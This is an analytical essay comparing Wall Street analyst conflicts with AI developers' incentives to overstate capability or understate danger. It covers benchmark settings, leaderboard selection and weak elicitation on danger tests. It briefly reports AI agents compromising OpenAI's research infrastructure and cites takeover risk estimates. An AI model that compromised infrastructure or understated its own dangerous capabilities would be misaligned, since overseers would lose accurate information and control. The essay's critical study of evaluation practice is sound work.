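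Grubman wrote his email in anger and threatened in it to downgrade Focal if it complained again. But he had no obvious reason to invent such a low opinion of a client, and he expressed it again in April, when he wrote after another telecommunications company went bankrupt that Focal and five others "must not remain buys". The head of investment banking told him that downgrades would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman kept all six at "buy" for at least two more months, and two of them until November.

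The firm's internal reviews show how differently his audiences saw him.

| Who assessed Grubman | Rank in 2000 | Rank in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment bankers | 1st | 23rd of 98 |
| Sales staff for institutions | 16th of 113 | 46th of 115 |
| Brokers for individual investors | last | last |

The best-known allegation concerns AT&T. Sanford Weill, who ran Citigroup and sat on AT&T's board, asked Grubman to take a "fresh look" at the company. Grubman asked Weill to help his children get into a selective nursery school in New York. In November 1999 Grubman raised AT&T from "neutral" to "buy", and he later said privately that he had done it to get his children into the school. Citigroup pledged $1 million to the institution that ran the school, and Salomon Smith Barney earned $63 million from AT&T's next big share sale. CBS News reported that Weill acknowledged helping with the school but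 denied that his help or the donation was in exchange for the upgrade.

Grubman agreed to pay $15 million and accept a permanent ban from the securities industry, without admitting or denying the regulators' findings (SEC, 2003).

### The Global Settlement and its effects

Grubman's case was part of the Global Settlement, a wider action against ten large investment firms and two analysts. The SEC also accused the other analyst, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch, of publishing views that contradicted his private ones. A federal court approved the terms in October 2003, and two more banks settled in 2004.

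Penalties made up only about a third of the $1.4 billion total, though people often describe all of it as a fine. The SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* lists $497 million in penalties, $397 million in surrendered gains, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education.

The settlement also barred the firms from paying analysts for investment banking work or taking them to meetings at which bankers competed for business. For five years, each firm had to offer its customers research from at least three independent companies. Each firm also had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price targets so that investors could judge them.

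Studies found that recommendations became less optimistic afterwards. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and colleagues, 2009) found that a banking relationship no longer made an optimistic recommendation more likely, although analysts were still reluctant to be pessimistic about their banks' clients. But recommendations did not become more profitable to follow, and earnings forecasts became less accurate.

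Large investors already discounted favourable recommendations, so removing the exaggeration gave them no new information, which helps explain the lack of extra profit. Small investors, who had taken the advice at face value, stood to gain more. At about the same time, many firms also replaced their five-point scales with three-point ones, which left analysts with fewer ways to distinguish between stocks. Kadan and colleagues found that optimistic recommendations became more informative because they were rarer, while neutral and pessimistic ones became less informative.

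The fall in forecast accuracy has several possible causes. Since October 2000, an SEC rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure has barred companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before everybody else. Analysts who lost that access would forecast less accurately even if they became more honest. The settlement could also have reduced accuracy by cutting off banking money that had helped pay for research, leaving firms able to afford fewer experienced analysts. The two changes came within three years of each other, after a stock market crash, so a simple comparison of accuracy before and after cannot separate their effects.

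A comparison between banks helps to rule out the crash as an alternative explanation for the gloomier recommendations. In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller compared banks that were part of the settlement with banks that were not. Both groups went through the same crash and faced the same new industry rules. The bias in favour of banking clients fell substantially at the banks in the settlement and persisted at the others. This is the best evidence that the settlement itself reduced distortion. It does not show which part of the settlement was responsible, because the same banks had to separate research from banking, pay penalties and face public embarrassment.

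### The end of the settlement

The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end those that remained, subject to the court's approval, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, chief executive of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

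FINRA's Rule 2241, adopted in 2015, still imposes many of the same duties and covers more than 250 other firms. Under the rule, investment bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. The main protection lost is the settlement's near-total ban on direct conversations between bankers and analysts. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) relays the banks' example that a banker could not even ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call. Rule 2241 instead requires each firm to maintain barriers and procedures that protect analysts from pressure.

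Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change could corrupt analysts again. Cook replies that the old restrictions did not prevent misconduct. In 2014, analysts at firms covered by the settlement and at firms outside it broke the rules on soliciting business while competing for the same IPO, and FINRA punished both groups under its own rules.

Cook is defending rules that his organisation wrote, and one failure does not show that the settlement had no effect. Corwin and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that the settlement achieved something industry rules alone did not. But those rules were earlier and less extensive than Rule 2241, in force since 2015, so the comparison cannot show whether Rule 2241 is enough.

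The remaining rules may also change. FINRA's agenda for October 2026 includes a plan to "streamline" its research rules as far as the law allows. FINRA met with the industry in January 2026, but in October it was still gathering opinions and had not published a proposal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires safeguards between research and investment banking, so FINRA could not remove them entirely on its own.

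## What AI developers gain from high and low estimates

A bank that wanted a company's business had an obvious reason to praise that company's shares, but an AI developer has some audiences that reward overestimates and others that reward underestimates. Its estimates of capability and danger are also hard to separate, because a model that can find flaws in a customer's software can find them for a thief.

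### Which error pays with which audience

| Audience | Error that pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Capability too high | They pay for training before they can see the result |
| Customers | Capability too high | They buy the model that seems most useful |
| Recruits | Capability too high, sometimes risk too high | Many want to build the most advanced systems, and some want to make them safe |
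| Insurers | Risk too low | They charge less to cover a smaller risk |
| Regulators | Risk too low, or too high if new rules would hurt rivals more | They can delay a product or restrict a whole market |
| The developer's own safety policy | Risk too low | A high estimate triggers safeguards or a delay |
| Press and public | Risk too high | A frightening product sounds like a powerful one |

Investors depend on forecasts more than most buyers do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Anthropic's chief executive described measuring how models improved with more data and computing power when training one cost $1,000 or $10,000. He and his colleagues forecast that the trend would continue at $10 billion. Anyone who invests that $10 billion is relying on their forecast.

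The pressure towards low risk estimates is unusually well documented because Holden Karnofsky, who worked under it, has described it. He helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally committed the company to pause development if a model crossed certain thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, so his account is evidence that the company had an interest in low estimates, but not that this interest distorted its judgements. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

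In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. That score is just below the limit but may be genuine, because xAI may have kept training the model until it really passed.

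A developer that interprets its own rules has less need to distort its estimates, because it can also avoid a duty by reporting an estimate accurately and disputing what the rule requires. OpenAI did something similar in February 2026. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, then argued that its policy was ambiguous and required certain extra safeguards only if the model could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators found the policy's wording clear.

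People who guess the direction of a distortion from incentives alone can get it wrong. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey that Epoch AI, a research group, later analysed. Many thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because the scores would attract scrutiny. The median forecast for the best score was 62 per cent, and the result was 82 per cent. The median respondent also saw only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks respondents overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport, but made a bigger mistake by underestimating how much the models could help a non-expert. OpenAI could still have published a lower estimate than its private one.

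### Whether risk warnings are marketing

In 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a model called Claude Mythos to the public, saying it was too dangerous. Brian Phillips of *The Ringer* replied that AI companies had made "wildly overwrought claims" about their products from the beginning and had called models too dangerous to release before. Jim Naureckas (2026), who writes for the media watchdog FAIR, thought such exaggeration could plausibly explain why people who say AI might destroy humanity keep building it.

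Quanta Magazine (2026) criticizes system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's training, failures and safety. Companies publish them voluntarily, although they look like compulsory product warnings. In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI told an alarming story about the model without mentioning the human prompts and interventions involved. The magazine suggests that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

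Other critics think the warnings serve a political purpose. The linguist Emily Bender called them part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and worker exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of future catastrophe made present harms look small while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Big Think that the big technology companies are the ones using fear of AI.

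Some of these accounts make conflicting predictions. AlgorithmWatch thinks developers issue warnings to fend off regulation, whereas a developer that hopes to burden its rivals needs the warnings to produce regulation. A developer could have both motives, since it may oppose one rule and welcome another. Amodei, for example, told the Council on Foreign Relations that American limits on chip exports to China, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, were "quite essential". But a theory is hard to refute if it can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it.

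Defenders reply that some of the same people gave warnings before they had anything to sell. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine learning systems could cause accidents. He says he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. This is good evidence that he believes his warnings, but weaker evidence that the market has no influence on which warnings people hear. Investors may prefer founders whose sincere beliefs make the product sound momentous, much as banks may hire naturally optimistic analysts.

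Researchers outside the companies also see serious danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Fortune (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, accuses Amodei of hype about AI's progress, so he is unlikely to be repeating Anthropic's advertising when he puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20 per cent.

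Some companies have also accepted delays. Amodei says Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT made chatbots famous, and that this had real commercial consequences. Withholding Mythos is weaker evidence of caution because it brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity, while the earlier delay probably brought little, since the company had no product yet.

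In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra model after early signs of critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, but that increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. OpenAI therefore lost much less research capacity than the 59.2 per cent fall alone would suggest.

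Warnings can also be bad for business. Fortune (2026) says airlines learned not to remind passengers of danger, but argues that Amodei's warnings won over engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. The US government threatened Anthropic with a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries because the company insisted on limits to military use of its models, according to an interview with Amodei transcribed by The Singju Post. That dispute was about how the government could use the models, however, rather than Anthropic's estimates of their danger.

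The Disaster Recovery Journal stands between the two camps. It finds Anthropic's security research often insightful, but accuses the company of "selecting and framing real risks" to suit its commercial position, though not of lying. This is probably the hardest charge to answer, because a developer can mislead people by selecting true statements that it sincerely believes.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

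If warnings are mainly advertising, a developer would probably emphasize them more to customers and investors than to officials who could act on them, and soften them when the remedy would cost it money. A sincere developer would probably give every audience much the same estimate. One way to test this, based on Malmendier and Shanthikumar's comparison of analysts' recommendations and forecasts, is to compare statements about one model, made at about the same time, to audiences that want to hear different things. The statements could come from sales presentations, evidence to legislatures, safety reports and, in Anthropic's case, a securities filing. Internal messages would be even better evidence, as they were in Jack Grubman's case.

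Anthropic's behaviour over SB 53, a California law that makes developers publish safety frameworks and follow them, gives some support to each side. Anthropic endorsed the bill, although the law would bind the company. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner compliance framework that attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. That might show that Anthropic's support was shallow, or only that its lawyers were cautious.

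Selective storytelling is easier to check. A developer could publish the full record of an alarming episode, including every prompt and human intervention, so that outsiders could judge how much the model did by itself. Outsiders can also test a warning's claims about what a model can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that an early version of Mythos found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. If the software's owners confirm the vulnerabilities, the claim was not exaggerated, whatever Anthropic's reason for making it.

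### Dated predictions by heads of AI companies

Predictions with a date allow a rougher check on optimism. Amodei's words below come from the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, and Mark Zuckerberg's come from Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code*. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The others are from Jessica Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*.

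| Who and when | Exact words | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Probably missed |
| Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025 | "most of the code that's going towards these efforts is written by AI" | April to October 2026 | Unclear |
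| Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Musk, 2025, on superintelligence | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met by early December 2026 |
| Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | "by September of next year, we have an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
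| OpenAI, 2025 | "we will have systems that can make more significant discoveries" | 2028 | Met more than a year early |

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Greenblatt charitably assumed he meant Anthropic's own, and estimated in October 2025 that AI was writing about half of the code the company added to its products and systems. Anthropic's official figure for May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, was more than 80 per cent. The share was lower elsewhere. Developers at more than 400 companies reported an average of 27.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9 per cent in the second, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026).

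Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on what is counted. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that used software to detect AI-written code and found that nearly 30 per cent of American coding was AI-assisted by late 2024, more than DX's respondents reported over a year later. Daring Fireball guessed in *Claim Chowder* (March 2026) that AI was already generating at least 90 per cent of all new lines, and called Amodei's remarks "too facile" rather than wrong. AI also tends to write more lines than people do for the same job, which raises its share of the lines more than its share of the work.

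Amodei's later defence of his forecast is more troubling than the miss itself, which could easily have been an honest error. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When his interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, he replied that this held on many teams but not uniformly. He was now describing the present, so Anthropic could have checked the figure. Greenblatt thinks Amodei had only a vague sense of it, but also points out that he had an incentive to make the prediction look right and progress look fast.

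In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created the company's coding tool, went further and said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The company's official figure four months later was lower, though the two figures may have measured different things. The difference fits Greenblatt's advice to trust the company's precise written claims over its staff's casual remarks.

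Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". An error of that size is small in a ten-year forecast but several times the length of a three-to-six-month forecast.

Several predictions contain words that protect the speaker. Amodei's "may" makes his second prediction almost impossible to refute, and Altman called his goal only "plausible". Zuckerberg was discussing Meta's work on its own AI agents, and Engadget noted that his timeline had changed in less than five months. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes another version of his prediction from the same month, in which AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* reports that Meta gave no figures for the gain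 when he credited AI with speeding up its software development in 2026.

OpenAI judged for itself whether it had built a research intern, by which it meant a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its own data show real progress, but over the six months to July 2026, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

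OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, by contrast, was too cautious. In 2025 it expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, was also slightly too cautious. He predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, but Anthropic reports that by about March Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours.

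### How independent forecasters did

The survey that Epoch AI analysed covers the same period as Amodei's first prediction. Its median forecasts were almost exact for tests of machine learning research (1.1, against a result of 1.13) and advanced mathematics (40 per cent, against 40.7). They were too high for a test of repairing software (88 per cent, against 80.9) and too low for tests of using a computer (60 per cent, against 72.6) and hacking. The biggest miss was the forecast of combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

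Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their better record suggests that enthusiasm about AI need not produce forecasts as premature as Amodei's or Musk's. But their questions were easier, since they concerned fixed tests with earlier scores to extrapolate from, and taking the median of 421 answers reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Collections like Taylor's also include executives' predictions partly because they are bold, as Taylor acknowledges.

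The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Outsiders miss often too, although the report's hit rate of 48 per cent cannot be compared directly with the executives' record because the questions were different.

The closest comparison is between Greenblatt and Amodei, who forecast the same thing. Greenblatt interprets Amodei's words as giving about a 65 per cent chance that AI would write 90 per cent of the code within six months, and so about a 35 per cent chance that it would not, which is what happened. Greenblatt had predicted this outcome, and he estimates that he would have given it a little over twice the probability Amodei did. One question is too few to rank two forecasters, but a more important forecast is almost due. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines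 by late 2026 or early 2027.

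## Developers' capability claims compared with outside measurements

Outsiders can already test a developer's claims about what its current models can do, but they must wait until 2027 to check a forecast about that year. The results of these tests depend heavily on how each party runs them.

### How a developer arrives at a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bug reports from software projects. The model reads a report and writes a fix, and a program runs tests to see whether the fix works. The score is the percentage of bugs the model fixes.

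The scoring leaves little room for opinion, but the developer makes several choices that affect the result. It chooses the benchmark and the model version, sets how much computing time the model may use, and supplies the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. It then decides which scores to publish.

A model's reported success rate depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task on 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^k. For ten attempts that is 65 per cent, so a developer could truthfully report either 10 or 65 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is more useful to a customer who wants reliable work, but the 65 per cent figure is often more relevant to danger, because an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one.

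Scaffolds and other settings can also change a score by several points. *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)*, a Princeton leaderboard page, lists two results for one model on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives two of Anthropic's scores for that model on SWE-bench Verified. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) compares OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI reports a lower score than Anthropic did for an earlier Claude model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

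| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CORE-Bench Hard | 24.4% | 37.8% | Scaffold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 63.7% | 70.3% | Parallel attempts, with the best one selected |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 68% (Epoch AI) | 76.3% (OpenAI) | Mainly the scaffold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), GPQA Diamond | 55% (Epoch AI) | 65% (Anthropic) | Unclear, because the settings were not published |

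A developer can get the high or low score it wants by choosing more or less generous settings, without reporting a false number. But a low score does not show that nobody tried to get a high one. On CORE-Bench Hard, the scaffold built for that benchmark produced a worse result than a general-purpose scaffold.

Developers also choose how to get the rival scores they compare their models against. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers had rerun the rival models under a common setup for only eight of the reports, and had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports for 22. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also uses the scores that rival companies reported for their own models. Google disclosed this, and added that the SWE-bench scores came from different scaffolds. Readers therefore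 can't tell how much of a seven-point gap between Gemini and Claude in its table is due to the models.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI said its unreleased model o3 could solve more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model in 2025 and got a score of about 10 per cent, according to Dataconomy.

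The two tests differed in several ways. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which gave the model a lot of computing time on each problem. Epoch AI pointed out that the problems may have differed too, since it used a version of the benchmark with 290 problems and an older version had 180. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 before its release, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes it as saying that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

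OpenAI's original results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. The 25 per cent figure may therefore have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but it was a poor guide to the one customers could buy. OpenAI seems more likely to have selected a favourable result than to have reported a false one.

Epoch AI was not entirely independent either. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and paid for the test's 300 core problems, and that Epoch AI had not explained this clearly enough. Crouse writes in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI also owns the content. Epoch AI still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

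### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 17 points above another should win about 52.4 per cent of their contests, so a small advantage can move a model up several places.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

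The bias is the same as in rating shopping, where the best of several honest ratings is too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to measure this bias. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

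They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Nine other models scored between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version of a product is a normal part of development. The bias comes from the part of the gap due to luck.

The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues ran simulations, but in one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 from testing 20. They disclose that most of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. The experiment with identical copies is more convincing because it is simple, although it involved only one pair.

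Companies that enter more models also collect more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70 per cent from the Arena, its win rate on a test similar to the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. An outsider who repeated that test would confirm the higher score, even though the model had not become much more useful in general.

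### Low scores on danger tests

RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering tasks in machine learning. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches an expert's. The benchmark comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work without supervision. Developers have used it to judge whether a model could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran four of the seven tasks in early 2025 and reported an average score of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) says that the previous model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR tested it on the same tasks. If those figures are right, the difference between testers was about ten times the difference between models. In its report, Anthropic shows the older model's results only in a chart and warns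 that its scores are "not directly comparable" with METR's because of infrastructure differences.

Stein-Perlman blames poor elicitation, but the two organisations may also have counted attempts differently. Anthropic reported an average, while METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a method that keeps the best of several attempts. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had not investigated how METR reported its results. The gap between 0.21 and 0.51 is therefore weak evidence about how hard Anthropic tried.

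The way a developer counts attempts can greatly change a model's reported score. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench. In May 2025 Google recalculated the figure "using METR's methodology" and published 0.73. A model could earn both scores if, for example, it matched the expert on 15 per cent of its attempts and scored zero on the rest. Its average would be 0.15, but if the tester kept the best of eight attempts, its expected score would be 1 − 0.85^8 = 0.73.

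Google published the correction itself, which is evidence against deliberate concealment. But it left its conclusion unchanged and, in the text beside the new figure, still put the model at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of human expert performance. Readers may reasonably wonder which of the two numbers the safety decision was based on.

Meta provides a clearer case of weak elicitation. It gave language models a set of hacking tests, got low scores and concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. Other researchers then let a model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one of the tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman objects that Meta's method would have produced a reassuring result whether or not the model was dangerous, though he doesn't think it was. In the next version of the tests, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as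 a limitation but used the same method. Because Meta knew about the fault by then, it is harder to call the second set of low scores an honest error, though Meta may only have wanted to save effort.

Some of these tests have since become too easy for models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which uses METR's data and marks each run as a success or a failure, shows Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding about 97 per cent of the time.

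### Whether developers try harder on product benchmarks

A developer usually gains from a high score on a product benchmark and a low score on a danger test. If these incentives affect its work, it is likely to put more effort into eliciting good performance on the benchmark than on the danger test. Analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts allow a similar comparison.

Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified both to present Claude 3.7 Sonnet to customers and to assess its dangers, so the two sets of results can be partly compared. For customers, it published a score of 63.7 per cent, or 70.3 per cent with parallel attempts. For the danger assessment, it selected 42 of the harder problems and averaged the results of single attempts. The model solved 23 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that Anthropic had set as a warning level. Anthropic gave no figure for parallel attempts on this set.

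That fits the suspicion, but other tests in the same report do not. Anthropic counted most hacking challenges as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. On biology tests, Anthropic took the best of several answers and, where possible, used a version of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. These methods give the model a better chance of a high score than the method behind the 63.7 per cent figure.

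Some justified precautions also lower danger scores. Google forbids internet access in these tests for security, so it left out two RE-Bench tasks and five hacking challenges that required it, although an attacker would be able to use the internet.

Small differences in effort matter most when a result is close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's tests required the model to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and a success rate of 20 per cent would have counted as a warning. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13 per cent, which Anthropic described as below the threshold "but close to it". If the model's true success rate had been 20 per cent, it would still have scored that low about one time in four.

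Some danger tests have understated what models could do, but the published data do not show whether developers try harder on product benchmarks. The data do not include how much staff time or computing power a company used on each test, and Stein-Perlman calls his own examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked". *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run a company's tests with a standard setup and, if the company wants, with its own tools as well, then publish both scores. Doing this for both danger tests and product benchmarks would show whether a company's tools raise its product scores more than its danger scores.

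### From scores to conclusions

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report test results and then declare a model safe without explaining how the results show that it is. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at these, but did not define sufficient success.

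A company that keeps its threshold vague can choose it after seeing the score. Anthropic did set some thresholds in advance. In one trial, participants had 12 hours to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and an average score of 80 per cent among those using the model would have counted as a warning. The two groups that used it averaged 50 and 57 per cent. Anthropic also said that one set of biology questions had become so easy that it could not be used to rule out danger. But Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic dropped this caveat in its report on the next generation of models and recorded them only as below the threshold.

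One commenter on the post defended the high thresholds, arguing that benchmark tasks require little long-term memory and no continuous learning, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of limited use in a real project. Anthropic similarly says that expert-level scores may not translate into real-world ability. This is a reasonable argument for not treating a high score as proof of danger. But companies must then base their conclusions about danger on other evidence, and Stein-Perlman complains that they don't explain what that evidence is.

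Secrecy accounts for some of the omissions. Anthropic withholds certain biological thresholds and results because it considers them sensitive, but says it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports also leave out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model, but secrecy would not explain those omissions.

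### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Developers can also make honest errors about their own models. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of PaLM, a Google model that performed worse in use than its announcement suggested. Most models improve when users ask them to reason step by step, but PaLM often got worse.

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI tools. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

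These programmers were not selling AI, but they still erred in the direction that would suit a company selling it. An AI developer that asks its staff how much faster AI makes them work could therefore get an inflated answer even if everyone answers honestly. METR made a similar point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which questioned Anthropic's use of a staff survey.

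The finding about speed is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that newer models probably do make programmers materially faster, but METR could not measure the gain reliably. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they did not want to work without AI on tasks they expected it to speed up. The study therefore lost many of the cases in which AI would have helped most, and the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many programmers also ran several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task was hard to define.

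The original trial still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI helps or hinders their own work, but it does not establish that they overestimate the benefit today.

### Comparisons up to 2026

Developers' scores on standard question-and-answer tests are now close to independent ones. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, one from each company. It found no statistically significant differences and concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare.

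The comparison could have missed a small bias. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of two to three points, so only a gap of about four to six points would have counted as significant. For one of the eight models, the published score came from an outside tester. The developer's score was higher than Epoch AI's for six of the other seven, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the developer's score would be higher for at least six of the seven about 6 per cent of the time.

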